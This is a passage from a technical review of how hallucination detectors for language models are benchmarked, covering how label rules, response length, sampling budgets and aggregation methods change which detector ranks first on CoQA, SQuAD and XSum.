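On SQuAD with Llama, eRank falls from first place to fourth, while semantic entropy barely changes (0.707 under ROUGE-L, 0.705 under the judge). The results come from single runs unless the paper says otherwise, so the table has no standard deviations. With 4,150 questions, eRank's drop of 0.13 is hard to attribute to chance. Semantic entropy's lead over perplexity under the judge, 0.705 against 0.687, is much less certain.

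The paper's abstract reports drops of up to 45.9%. The largest is for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues divided the difference of 0.268 by the lower value. Most readers would expect it to be divided by the higher value, the ROUGE-L score, which gives 31%. The paper is also inconsistent, giving the fall in eRank's average for Llama, from 0.765 to 0.638, as 20.2% in one table and 16.7% in another. Neither kind of percentage is very informative for a score whose chance level is 0.5. Perplexity's advantage over chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

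This example also calls for caution because the code may have picked the better direction for each score. None of the 216 ROC AUC values in the paper's full tables is below 0.5, even though several detectors are close to chance. Perplexity was lower for Mistral's longer answers (a correlation of −0.42), and ROUGE-L tends to label long answers as hallucinated, so the 0.852 may come from treating low perplexity as the sign of a hallucination, the reverse of its normal use.

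Worked examples in the prompt brought the two rules closer together, because they led the models to give shorter answers. Without examples, ROUGE-L labelled 24.2% of Llama's NQ-Open answers as correct and the judge labelled 43.2%. With five examples, the shares were 28.1% and 29.2%. The best detector for Llama was then the same under both rules on NQ-Open and SQuAD, but the best detector for Mistral still depended on the rule on all three datasets.

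Changing the labelling rule doesn't always have a large effect on ROC AUC. *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a study of how alignment training affects uncertainty estimates, relabelled 790 answers using a small judge model instead of word overlap. The share of answers labelled correct rose from 25.9% to 54.6%, but the ROC AUC of the detector under test rose only from 0.571 to 0.599, with overlapping confidence intervals.

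### When the detector and the label rule both depend on length

Santilli and colleagues explain why a bad labelling rule can change the ranking of detectors rather than just obscure the differences between them. This can happen when the label errors are related to a detector's scores.

Suppose half of a model's responses are wrong and half are long, and that length is unrelated to being wrong. A perfect detector has a ROC AUC of 1, and a detector that only checks whether the response is long has 0.5. Now suppose the label rule labels every wrong response as hallucinated, but also every long correct one. Two thirds of the responses labelled hallucinated are then long, and all the responses labelled correct are short. If we pair each response labelled hallucinated with each one labelled correct, the length detector scores the first higher in two thirds of the pairs and ties in the rest. Ties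 count as half, so its ROC AUC is 2/3 + 1/6 = 0.83. The perfect detector also gets 0.83, because a third of the responses labelled hallucinated are correct and it gives them a low score.

If the rule had instead mislabelled the same number of correct responses at random, the perfect detector's AUC would still have fallen to 0.83, but the length detector's AUC would have stayed at 0.5.

| Labels | Perfect detector | Length detector |
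|---|---|---|
| True labels | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Long correct responses labelled hallucinated | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Half of correct responses labelled hallucinated at random | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Testing a million responses, or repeating the evaluation a hundred times, would still give 0.83 for the length detector, because every run uses the same biased labelling rule. More data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, and a small standard deviation over runs doesn't show that the labels are unbiased.

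Many detectors depend on response length. Santilli and colleagues point to negative sequence probability, which multiplies the probabilities of all tokens in the response and changes the sign. Each factor is below 1, so a longer response looks more uncertain even if each token is just as probable. In Janiak and colleagues' study, the correlation with length was between 0.76 and 0.89 for eRank and EigenScore, and lower for semantic entropy, at 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral.

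To see whether this affects real comparisons, Santilli and colleagues scored eight detection methods on four datasets and four language models under seven label rules, changing nothing else. Counting the tokens or characters in a response was competitive with the detectors under rules based on word overlap or embeddings, but came last under judge models. They also had four people label each of 450 responses, and found that judge models agreed best with the human labels, followed by the recall version of ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 1.

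Janiak and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With ROUGE-L labels, the number of tokens in the answer beat all six detectors in five of the six settings without worked examples. Its ROC AUC for Mistral on NQ-Open was 0.934 with those labels and 0.634 with the judge's labels. Janiak and colleagues also repeated sentences within Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. With ROUGE-L labels, four repetitions raised a ROC AUC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

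A detector can still legitimately use length, because Mistral's wrong answers are longer on average according to the judge. The bias comes from labelling correct answers as wrong because they are long.

Random errors in the labels are less harmful. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if each label has a probability p of being flipped, the expected result is

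noisy ROC AUC = ROC AUC × (1 − 2p) + p.

With 10% of the labels flipped, an AUC of 0.90 becomes 0.82 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Both move towards 0.5 and the gap between them shrinks, but their order stays the same. Santilli and colleagues call the result in this case "noisy but unbiased", although only the ranking is unbiased.

The formula is exact only when the two classes are the same size. If 10% of responses are hallucinated and 10% of the labels are flipped, half of the responses labelled hallucinated are correct, and an AUC of 0.90 falls to about 0.70. Flipped labels also add random variation in a finite test set, so two detectors with similar AUCs can still change order. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives the same average shift for balanced classes and warns that the worst-case shift is much larger, because a few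 wrong labels on responses with extreme scores affect many pairs.

### Choosing a rule to favour a detector

A researcher with several label rules to choose from can pick the one that makes a new detector look best. To test how much this choice could improve a method's rank, Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favourable rule and settings for each method, then counted how often it reached the top three on question-answering datasets. Their reference was an average over several judge models.

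The method that scores a response by its least probable token was in the top three 12.5% of the time under the reference, and 50% of the time when the rule was chosen in its favour. Perplexity rose from 12.5% to 44%, and answer length from 31% to 56%. TokenSAR, which weights tokens by their importance to the meaning, did not gain. The experiment does not show that anyone has chosen a rule this way on purpose, but a researcher who tries a few cut-offs and keeps the one with the clearest results could get the same effect unintentionally.

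They propose four remedies, the most direct of which is to label the responses several times with different judge models and prompts, compute a ROC AUC from each set of labels, and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the ROC AUC could reach 0.04, as large as many published gaps between detectors. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten brought little further gain. Averaging removes the quirks of individual judges but not mistakes that all of them make.

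Another remedy is to use tasks whose outputs can be checked exactly, such as programming problems with unit tests or texts that must meet a formal constraint. This removes the labelling problem, but a detector that works on code may not work on news summaries.

A third approach is to test whether a detector's score rises when the input gets worse. Ielanskyi and colleagues used questions that have no answer in the passage, and CoQA and SQuAD passages with some words shuffled. These tests don't require anyone to judge the response. However, they measure whether a detector detects difficult input, and a model can still answer correctly from a partly shuffled passage.

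Finally, they suggest combining results from many settings into an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. Each setting counts as a game between two detectors, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated detector odds of about ten to one of winning the next game. This makes it harder to highlight a few favourable columns in a large table, but biased labels will still produce biased ratings.

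### How Bazarova and colleagues labelled CoQA, SQuAD and XSum

The comparison behind TOHA combines several of these rules. For CoQA and SQuAD, Bazarova and colleagues computed ROUGE-L and checked for substring matches.

1. They labelled a response as grounded if its ROUGE-L score was 1, meaning that it matched a reference answer word for word.
2. They treated a response as a possible hallucination if its score was 0.3 or lower and it didn't contain any reference answer.
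3. They passed the possible hallucinations to GPT-4o and kept those that it confirmed.
4. They left out everything else.

For XSum they skipped the first two steps and used GPT-4o to label all the summaries, because a good summary can look quite different from the reference.

The procedure for question answering avoids the worst errors of ROUGE-L. It would drop both examples from the start of this section, because the long answer about *Pride and Prejudice* contains "1813" and "23 episodes" scores 0.5. But leaving out such cases also makes the test easier, because partly correct answers and correct answers in unusual words are hard for detectors to classify, as well as for label rules.

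Suppose half of the responses in each class are clear and half are ambiguous. A detector might order 95% of the pairs correctly when both responses are clear, 80% when only one is, and 55% when neither is. Its ROC AUC on all responses is ¼ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.80 + ¼ × 0.55 = 0.775. Removing the ambiguous responses raises it to 0.95.

XSum had no such filter, so its test set still contains the borderline summaries, and any labelling mistakes by GPT-4o lower the scores further. If 15% of GPT-4o's XSum labels were wrong at random, a detector with a true ROC AUC of 0.80 would get about 0.71. TOHA scores much higher on CoQA and SQuAD than on XSum, and part of that difference could come from the labelling, but it is unclear how much because summarisation also differs from question answering in other ways.

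The filter may also make the two classes differ in form. A grounded response has to match the reference exactly, and SQuAD's references are short phrases from the passage. But the SQuAD prompt asked for "a brief but complete sentence", so the filter would usually have removed correct answers that followed this instruction, while wrong answers in complete sentences could stay in. Detectors that react to length or sentence form would then have an advantage that has little to do with whether a response is correct.

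Bazarova and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels against those of three members of their team, who each labelled about 100 responses per dataset. They kept only the responses on which all three agreed. GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over five versions of the prompt, was 0.81 on CoQA and 0.85 on SQuAD. They report no such figure for XSum, the dataset that depends on GPT-4o most. The annotators agreed with each other 81% of the time on average. That is similar to GPT-4o's accuracy, but the comparison favours GPT-4o because it was tested only on responses clear enough for all three annotators to agree on.

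Across different wordings of the prompt, the accuracy of GPT-4o's labels stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 on SQuAD but ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 on CoQA. The paper's conclusion that the labels are robust to prompt wording therefore fits SQuAD better than CoQA.

### How far to trust judge models

The case for judge models is that they recognise paraphrases, don't penalise long answers much, and cost far less than annotators. Some checks have found them very accurate. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, GPT-4 matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples. *DRIFT* (2026) rejects string matching as unreliable and instead has GPT-4o judge the response, given the question and the reference answer.

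The judge's work is probably much easier with a reference answer, since the judge then only has to compare two short texts. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues studied a harder case with Trivia+, a benchmark of 3,224 examples in which models answer questions from source texts of up to 94,000 characters. They asked a leading commercial model to judge whether each response agreed with its source, and only 74.9% of its labels matched the human labels.

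They then scored several detectors against both the human labels and the judge's labels. They reported F1, which combines precision and recall at one threshold, rather than ROC AUC.

| Detector | F1 on human labels | F1 on the judge's labels | F1 with 15% of labels flipped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prompt with three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.613 |
| Judge prompt after automatic optimisation | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.607 |
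| SelfCheckGPT using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.611 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.620 |

On human labels, the four detectors' scores are within 0.03 of each other. On the judge's labels the range is 0.22, and the two detectors built from the judge's prompt are far ahead because they get credit for repeating its mistakes. This is the same kind of bias as with length, except that the detector and the label rule now assess the text in the same way. Randomly flipping labels lowered all the scores and left them close together, but the fine-tuned model moved from last place to first, since one draw of random errors is enough to change the order when the gaps are this small.

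Errors by individual annotators affected the scores less. When the researchers replaced final labels with those of an annotator who had disagreed, F1 changed by at most 0.014 for any detector. Mistakes in training labels are a separate problem and affect only detectors that learn from those labels. The fine-tuned model's F1 on clean test labels fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on the type of error. F1 hardly changed for the detectors that only used a few labelled examples in a prompt.

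A very inaccurate judge can badly distort a ranking. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) grouped judges by accuracy and compared the resulting rankings of seven uncertainty methods with the true ones. Judges with an F1 below 0.3 lowered the best method's scores and moved the worst method from seventh place to between second and fourth.

Santilli and colleagues recommend using judge models where possible, but only after checking them against human labels for each new task or dataset. They also warn against using the same language model in the judge and in the detector. Perplexity and TOHA avoid that overlap as long as a model other than the judge wrote the responses. Semantic entropy needs more care because it uses a model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, much as a judge compares a response with a reference. If both models make the same mistakes about meaning, semantic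 entropy will look better than it is. Janiak and colleagues used their human labels to check the two label rules but not to score the detectors, so semantic entropy's lead in all six settings was measured against GPT-4o-mini's labels.

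## How the best-scoring detector changes between CoQA, SQuAD and XSum

The detector with the highest ROC AUC often changes from one dataset to another, even when researchers score all detectors on the same responses with the same labels. It can also change with the language model and with the number of extra responses a detector is allowed to sample. Two comparisons cover CoQA, SQuAD and XSum together, one in the TOHA paper and one in the OpenHalDet benchmark.

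### TOHA and eight other detectors

Bazarova and colleagues tested instruction-tuned or chat versions of five language models: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Besides CoQA, SQuAD and XSum, they used two parts of RAGTruth, a collection of model responses annotated for hallucinations. These parts contain long answers to MS MARCO questions and summaries of news articles. RAGTruth has no responses from LLaMA-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, so the comparison covers 21 pairs of model and dataset rather than 25.

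The baselines include LLM-Check, which uses attention weights, and ReDeEP, which also works from the model's internal computations. These are the results for Mistral-7B, with the standard deviation over five data splits:

| Detector | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOHA | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.66 ± 0.05 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.86 ± 0.02 | 0.71 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.04 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 ± 0.02 | 0.70 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.03 |
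| EigenScore | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.71 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.04 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.73 ± 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.05 | 0.71 ± 0.02 |
| HaloScope | 0.62 ± 0.08 | 0.92 ± 0.07 | 0.62 ± 0.02 |
| LLM-Check | 0.60 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0.58 ± 0.04 |
| ReDeEP | 0.59 ± 0.03 | 0.45 ± 0.05 | 0.63 ± 0.04 |
| Perplexity | 0.54 ± 0.03 | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.54 ± 0.06 |

TOHA scores highest on CoQA and SQuAD, but maximum entropy scores highest on XSum. The rankings below first place change more. HaloScope is sixth on CoQA and second on SQuAD. Perplexity is last on CoQA, barely above chance, and third on SQuAD. ReDeEP does worse than chance on SQuAD and is fourth on XSum. Someone who tested only on CoQA would have discarded perplexity and HaloScope, two of the three best detectors on SQuAD.

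A detector's strength on a dataset depends on which model wrote the responses. With LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity's advantage on SQuAD reverses, and it scores 0.74 on CoQA and 0.46 on SQuAD. HaloScope's jump disappears with LLaMA-2-13B, where it scores 0.57 on CoQA and 0.55 on SQuAD.

The leaders for all five models are:

| Model | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | TOHA, 0.89 | TOHA, 0.96 | Maximum entropy, 0.71 |
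| LLaMA-2-7B | TOHA, 0.90 | TOHA, 0.87 | TOHA, 0.68 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | TOHA, 0.92 | TOHA, 0.88 | TOHA, 0.66 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | SelfCheckGPT, 0.91 | TOHA, 0.87 | SelfCheckGPT, 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maximum entropy, 0.85 | TOHA, 0.77 | SelfCheckGPT and TOHA, 0.69 |

TOHA scores highest on SQuAD with every model, but the runner-up is HaloScope for three models, EigenScore for LLaMA-2-7B and maximum entropy for LLaMA-2-13B. The best detector's ROC AUC is at least 0.85 on CoQA with every model, but never above 0.71 on XSum. On the news summaries in RAGTruth, the top scores are lower still, between 0.58 and 0.60.

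TOHA uses 100 labelled responses and most of its competitors use none, but the labels alone don't explain its lead, at least for LLaMA-2-13B. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the same number of labelled responses from that model, and it scored 0.65 on CoQA, 0.78 on SQuAD and 0.58 on XSum, compared with 0.92, 0.88 and 0.66 for TOHA.

The TOHA paper reports a 21.6% improvement on CoQA for LLaMA-2-7B. That figure is consistent with TOHA's relative gain over perplexity, whose ROC AUC was 0.74 against TOHA's 0.90. But the best competitor was semantic entropy at 0.76, which TOHA beat by 0.14.

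### More sampled answers can change the winner

In the results above, SelfCheckGPT used one extra response per prompt, and semantic entropy and EigenScore used five. Bazarova and colleagues chose these small numbers to keep the amount of computation closer to TOHA's. In their timing test on 16 MS MARCO examples, TOHA was about seven times faster than SelfCheckGPT, even when SelfCheckGPT used only one extra response.

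All three sampling methods were also run with 20 extra responses. For Mistral-7B on CoQA, SelfCheckGPT's ROC AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.93, passing TOHA's. On SQuAD it rose from 0.71 to 0.83 but stayed far below TOHA's, and on XSum it matched that of maximum entropy.

TOHA alone had the highest score in ten of the 15 settings on these three datasets with the small budget, and in eight with the large one. SelfCheckGPT's count rose from two to four. The other methods gained less from the larger budget, partly because they already had five samples. Semantic entropy rose from 0.83 to 0.86 for Mistral-7B on CoQA and fell from 0.55 to 0.54 for LLaMA-3.1-8B on SQuAD.

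The results with one generation per question are more useful to a company that can't afford 20. But a researcher who wants to know which signal best separates hallucinated from correct responses would learn more from the results with 20, where SelfCheckGPT does best on CoQA with Mistral-7B. If a table lists "SelfCheckGPT" without the number of samples, readers can't tell which of these settings it used.

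### OpenHalDet

Li and colleagues built *OpenHalDet* because detector papers use such different models, prompts and datasets that their results are hard to compare. Eight of its 17 datasets are for question answering, and the others cover answers based on retrieved documents, summarisation, mathematics, science, programming, tool use and reading comprehension in several languages. The four main models are Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, all instruction-tuned.

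The pipeline converts every dataset to a common format, and GPT-4o-mini labels the responses. 60% of the responses are for training the detectors that need it, 20% are for validation and 20% are for testing.

Self-evaluation is the benchmark's version of P(True), and its score is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being wrong. SEP, the semantic entropy probe, is a small classifier on hidden states. The original SEP learns to predict semantic entropy from a single response, but the benchmark's version learns from hallucination labels. The benchmark also has two versions of SelfCheckGPT. One measures how similar the sampled responses are, and the other, SelfCheckGPT-NLI, uses a separate model to estimate whether they contradict the main response.

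| Model | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRISM, 0.810 | PRISM, 0.902 | PRISM, 0.677 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MIND, 0.730 | PRISM, 0.816 | SelfCheckGPT-NLI, 0.700 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-evaluation, 0.751 | MIND, 0.865 | MIND, 0.674 |
| Qwen3-14B | MIND, 0.790 | SEP, 0.858 | PRISM, 0.665 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, PRISM leads on all three datasets, so a study of that model alone could have presented it as the clear winner. With Qwen3-14B, PRISM still leads on XSum and comes second on SQuAD, but it ranks ninth of 17 on CoQA, with a score of 0.587. With Llama-3.2-3B, SelfCheckGPT-NLI leads on XSum but ranks only twelfth on SQuAD.

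In five of the twelve cells, the best detector leads the runner-up by less than 0.01, which is too little to mean much because results from a single split can't show whether another split would reverse the order. The largest lead is 0.076, by SelfCheckGPT-NLI over PRISM on XSum.

Ten of the twelve leaders had trained on labelled responses from the same dataset, so the table is of limited use to someone without labels. Among the detectors that need no labels, self-evaluation is the best on SQuAD with all four models, and on CoQA and XSum with the two Qwen models. With the two Llama models, perplexity is the best on CoQA and SelfCheckGPT-NLI is the best on XSum, though its lead over perplexity with Llama-3.1-8B is only 0.0002. The best label-free detector therefore depends on the model family as well as the dataset.

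The datasets differ in difficulty much as they do in Bazarova and colleagues' results. The top scores are about 0.67 to 0.70 on XSum, 0.73 to 0.81 on CoQA and 0.82 to 0.90 on SQuAD. This agreement is useful evidence because the two groups labelled SQuAD and CoQA differently and used different versions of SQuAD.

Weak detectors look better in this benchmark than they would elsewhere. Li and colleagues chose the direction of each score using the test set, so none of their ROC AUC values is below 0.5. Bazarova and colleagues did not adjust the direction and report 0.39 for perplexity on CoQA with Qwen2.5-7B, which would be 0.61 under the benchmark's rule.

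Some of the HaloScope scores in the full results were probably copied by mistake. The scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B are identical to two decimals of a percent on nine of the 17 datasets, including CoQA and SQuAD. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because the two models wrote different responses.

For Qwen3-8B, length-normalised entropy has the same score as perplexity on 13 datasets, including all three discussed here. This is likely because the benchmark's code uses the average token improbability of the main response instead when the probabilities of the sampled responses are missing. That average ranks responses in the same order as perplexity, so the two scores on those datasets probably come from the same detector.

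### Disagreement on data with human labels

The labels for CoQA, SQuAD and XSum in both comparisons came wholly or partly from a judge model, but rankings are also unstable on human-labelled data. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied six types of hallucination metric on four datasets. Two, Begin and HaluEval, have existing responses with human labels. For the other two, TruthfulQA and FaithDial, they generated responses with 37 language models from five families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

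One study compared the metrics with human labels on three parts of Begin and two parts of HaluEval. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogues, reached an F1 of 0.83 on one part of Begin but 0.49 and 0.53 on the two parts of HaluEval, no better than random guessing. Knowledge-BERTScore, which measures how similar a response is to its source text, had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.83 on HaluEval's questions but 0.43 on the part of Begin where Critic did best. Three metrics came first on at least one of the five parts. GPT-4 as a judge varied least, with F1 between 0.66 and 0.84.

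The averages in the study are hard to compare because they use different measures. GPT-4's average of 0.74 is an F1 score, while the runner-up, a combination of several metrics, has an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.72. That area also depends on the share of hallucinations in each dataset, so differences in that share may explain part of the change from 0.43 to 0.83.

A separate analysis avoids this problem by measuring how far the metrics agree with each other. The rank correlations were mostly weak. On parts of Begin, two metrics were right about the same responses more than 80% of the time, but Kulkarni and colleagues found that both had labelled every response as hallucinated. Most of those responses were hallucinated, so both metrics were usually correct without distinguishing hallucinated responses from the others.

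The metrics also differed on which language models hallucinate less. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer questions, so their responses had little in common with the reference text and scored badly on Knowledge-BERTScore, but they scored well on Critic and GPT-4. Among the metrics the researchers considered most reliable, only GPT-4's ratings changed significantly with model size on both TruthfulQA and FaithDial.

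### One detector, one model and one dataset in three papers

If only the dataset and model affected a detector's score, two papers that used the same ones should report similar scores for it. Perplexity on CoQA with Llama-3.1-8B is a good test of this because perplexity has nothing to train or tune. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a third result for this setting. The paper's own detector is a language model that is given only the question and answer, chooses criteria for judging them, and gives a score from 1 to 10.

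Five detectors appear in all three papers. Their scores on CoQA with Llama-3.1-8B are:

| Detector | Bazarova and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.81 ± 0.02 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.91 ± 0.01 | 0.76 and 0.78 (two versions) | 0.71 ± 0.02 |
| EigenScore | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.52 ± 0.01 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.75 ± 0.05 |
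| HaloScope | 0.67 ± 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.72 ± 0.05 |

Perplexity's ROC AUC ranges from chance level to 0.81. This gap of 0.30 is six times the larger of the two reported spreads. Each spread measures how much the result varied between splits within one study, so it doesn't show what another research group would get.

The detectors' ranking changes too. SelfCheckGPT scores 0.40 higher than perplexity in the first column and 0.11 lower in the last. Eight of the ten pairs among these five detectors rank in opposite order in the first and last columns, although a few of the differences are small.

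The papers share a dataset name and, nominally, a model, but much else differs:

- **Model version.** Bazarova and colleagues and Li and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Yang and colleagues' results table has only "Llama-3.1-8b", which could mean either that version or the base model.
- **Prompt.** Bazarova and colleagues gave the passage and the earlier questions and answers, with no instruction. Yang and colleagues instructed the model to answer concisely from the context. Li and colleagues used the model's chat format with a system prompt.
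- **Decoding.** Yang and colleagues describe their test responses as coming from "greedy decoding with 5 beam search". These are two different procedures: greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, while beam search keeps several candidate sequences.
- **Labels.** Bazarova and colleagues combined word overlap with GPT-4o and left out ambiguous responses. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and dropped refusals. Yang and colleagues used BLEURT, a trained model that rates how close a response is in meaning to the reference, and counted a response as correct if it scored above 0.5.
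- **Test set.** Bazarova and colleagues had 706 responses for this setting, so about 177 in each test set. Yang and colleagues drew 3,000 question-answer pairs from CoQA and kept a quarter for testing, or about 750.
- **Score direction.** Li and colleagues set it on the test labels. Yang and colleagues' main results also have no value below 0.5, which may mean that they did something similar.

The settings for detectors other than perplexity also differed between the two papers. For EigenScore, Bazarova and colleagues used the last token's vector from layer 16, while Li and colleagues averaged over tokens in the last layer. Bazarova and colleagues gave SelfCheckGPT one extra response, and Li and colleagues gave it five.

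The labels could account for part of the difference. On another dataset, TriviaQA, Yang and colleagues labelled Llama-3.1-8B's answers in three ways. Perplexity got 0.81 with BLEURT and 0.85 with ROUGE, but only 0.54 with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. SelfCheckGPT stayed between 0.71 and 0.75. Janiak and colleagues had found a similar drop for perplexity when they replaced ROUGE-L with a judge. But Li and colleagues also used a judge and still got 0.78 for perplexity on CoQA, so the labels can't explain the whole difference.

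These gaps also rule out comparing detectors across papers. TOHA scored 0.87 on SQuAD with Llama-3.1-8B in its own paper, and PRISM scored 0.90 in *OpenHalDet*. Neither study tested both, and a difference of 0.03 doesn't show which is better when perplexity's score can differ by 0.27 between the same two studies on CoQA.

### Choosing an overall winner

A paper with results on many datasets usually names one detector as the best overall. Reasonable ways of combining the results can give different answers, as Bazarova and colleagues' results for LLaMA-3.1-8B show. The ranks below are out of all nine detectors, and tied detectors share the average of their places.

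| Detector | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum | Mean score | Average rank | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOHA | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.787 | 2.00 | 1 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.747 | 2.00 | 2 |
| HaloScope | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.687 | 4.67 | 0 |

TOHA has a higher mean than SelfCheckGPT because it is so far ahead on SQuAD. SelfCheckGPT wins on two of the three datasets, and their average ranks are equal. All three summaries are correct. The mean depends on the size of each gap, so one large gap can outweigh two smaller ones. The number of wins doesn't reflect the size of the gaps or whether a losing detector came second or last.

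A detector's average rank also depends on which other detectors are in the study. If the study had left out HaloScope, SelfCheckGPT would have moved from fourth to third on SQuAD. Its average rank would have improved to 1.67, ahead of TOHA's unchanged 2.00, even though neither detector's scores would have changed. A researcher could therefore alter the overall ranking by adding or removing a baseline, even unintentionally.

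The ranking also depends on the number of responses sampled. With 20 extra responses, SelfCheckGPT scores 0.95, 0.78 and 0.75 on the three datasets and ranks above TOHA by all three methods.

Using more datasets doesn't make one detector consistently best. With Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA has the highest mean ROC AUC over *OpenHalDet*'s 17 datasets, at 0.784 compared with 0.783 for PRISM. But PRISM comes first on seven datasets and SAPLMA on only two.

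The weight given to each kind of task also matters. Nearly half of the 17 datasets are for question answering, so a plain mean favours detectors that do well there. With Qwen3-8B, SAPLMA has the highest plain mean, 0.757, and MIND has 0.742. If we average the scores within each of the benchmark's eight task groups and then average the groups, MIND leads by 0.747 to 0.731. The better weighting depends on what the detector is for. A developer of a question-answering system could reasonably give more weight to the question-answering datasets, but should choose the weights before seeing the results.

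In this example, SAPLMA has the higher plain mean only because of HotpotQA, where it scores 0.953 and MIND scores 0.578. Without HotpotQA, MIND would have the higher plain mean too, 0.752 to 0.745.

That result is doubtful because one of the test sets behind it seems to have been very small. All 17 scores for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA are multiples of 1/64 or, where there is a tie, of 1/128. ROC AUC is a share of pairs, each made up of one hallucinated and one correct answer, so the test set seems to have had only 64 pairs, which could come from as few as 16 answers. The HotpotQA test set for Llama-3.2-3B had 996 answers. A plain mean gives both results the same weight as those from any other dataset, so a few answers from one model were enough to decide which detector came first over 17 datasets.

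## Why a dataset favours some detectors over others

CoQA and SQuAD mostly require short answers, while XSum requires a summary of about one sentence. This difference alone helps some detectors and hurts others. The prompt, accidental clues in the text, and how refusals are treated can also change which detector scores highest.

### Long and short responses

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response, so a single doubtful token affects it less when the response is longer. Suppose an ordinary token has an improbability of 0.3 and a doubtful one has 4. In a three-token answer, one doubtful token raises the average from 0.3 to 1.53. In a 30-token summary, it raises the average to only 0.42, and ordinary differences between summaries can easily hide that. Bazarova and colleagues say this dilution is why all their detectors are worse at distinguishing hallucinations in longer responses.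 It also affects TOHA, which divides its total by the number of response tokens.

Maximum entropy avoids dilution by keeping only the most uncertain position. It scored at least as high as perplexity in all 11 settings with summaries or long answers, while perplexity scored higher in four of the 10 settings with short answers. This pattern fits the dilution account. However, a longer response has more places where a correct word, such as a surname, is hard to predict, so accurate summaries can have high maximum entropy too. The best result for maximum entropy on long responses was 0.71.

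Very short answers give some detectors little to measure. For a single-token answer, TOHA has only one link, and the score for each attention head is 1 minus the largest attention weight between that token and the prompt. Bazarova and colleagues found that TOHA did worse on one-word SQuAD answers than on longer ones, though still better than chance.

Perplexity and maximum entropy depend on a single probability distribution when the answer is one token. If the model splits its probability between "13" and "thirteen", both detectors rate a correct answer as uncertain, and no other tokens offset this. Even so, the top scores are higher on CoQA and SQuAD than on XSum, probably because a short answer is usually right or wrong as a whole.

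### Different wordings and disagreement

Semantic entropy groups sampled responses that mean the same thing. This is fairly easy for "Henry" and "the baker Henry". But two faithful summaries of a long article may include different details, so neither implies the other and a strict grouping rule will separate them. If each of five samples ends up in its own group, semantic entropy reaches its maximum of 1.61, whether or not the main summary is accurate.

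Results for LLaMA-3.1-8B fit this explanation. Semantic entropy scored 0.78 on CoQA but 0.47 on XSum, and its XSum score was 0.46 when the number of extra samples increased from five to 20. SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions, and leaving out a detail does not contradict anything. Its XSum score rose from 0.68 to 0.75 with 20 samples. This evidence is indirect because Bazarova and colleagues don't report how many groups the summaries formed.

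A looser rule can fail in the opposite way. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) grouped responses whose embeddings, vectors that represent meaning, were similar enough. One of their datasets consists of invented financial texts full of similar names and figures. For 99% of the hallucinated summaries, all the samples fell into one group, which makes semantic entropy zero. A summary that attributes one company's revenue to another is very close in meaning to the correct summary, so the rule merged them. Semantic entropy had a ROC AUC of about 0.5 on this dataset with all four language models.

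Some questions also have several right answers. AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, includes one about the number of jurors in a criminal trial, for which 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A sampling-based detector would count this variation as evidence of hallucination. With GPT-4.1-mini, semantic entropy nevertheless did better on AmbigQA than on the other datasets, with a ROC AUC of 0.63, because the sampled answers in hallucinated cases disagreed more often. They all fell into one group in only 39% of those cases.

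### One dataset name, several tasks

Some tests called "SQuAD" keep the dataset's unanswerable questions, while Chen and colleagues drop them. The tests also differ in whether the model sees the passage each question is about. Bazarova and colleagues supply it, while Janiak and colleagues appear to withhold it.

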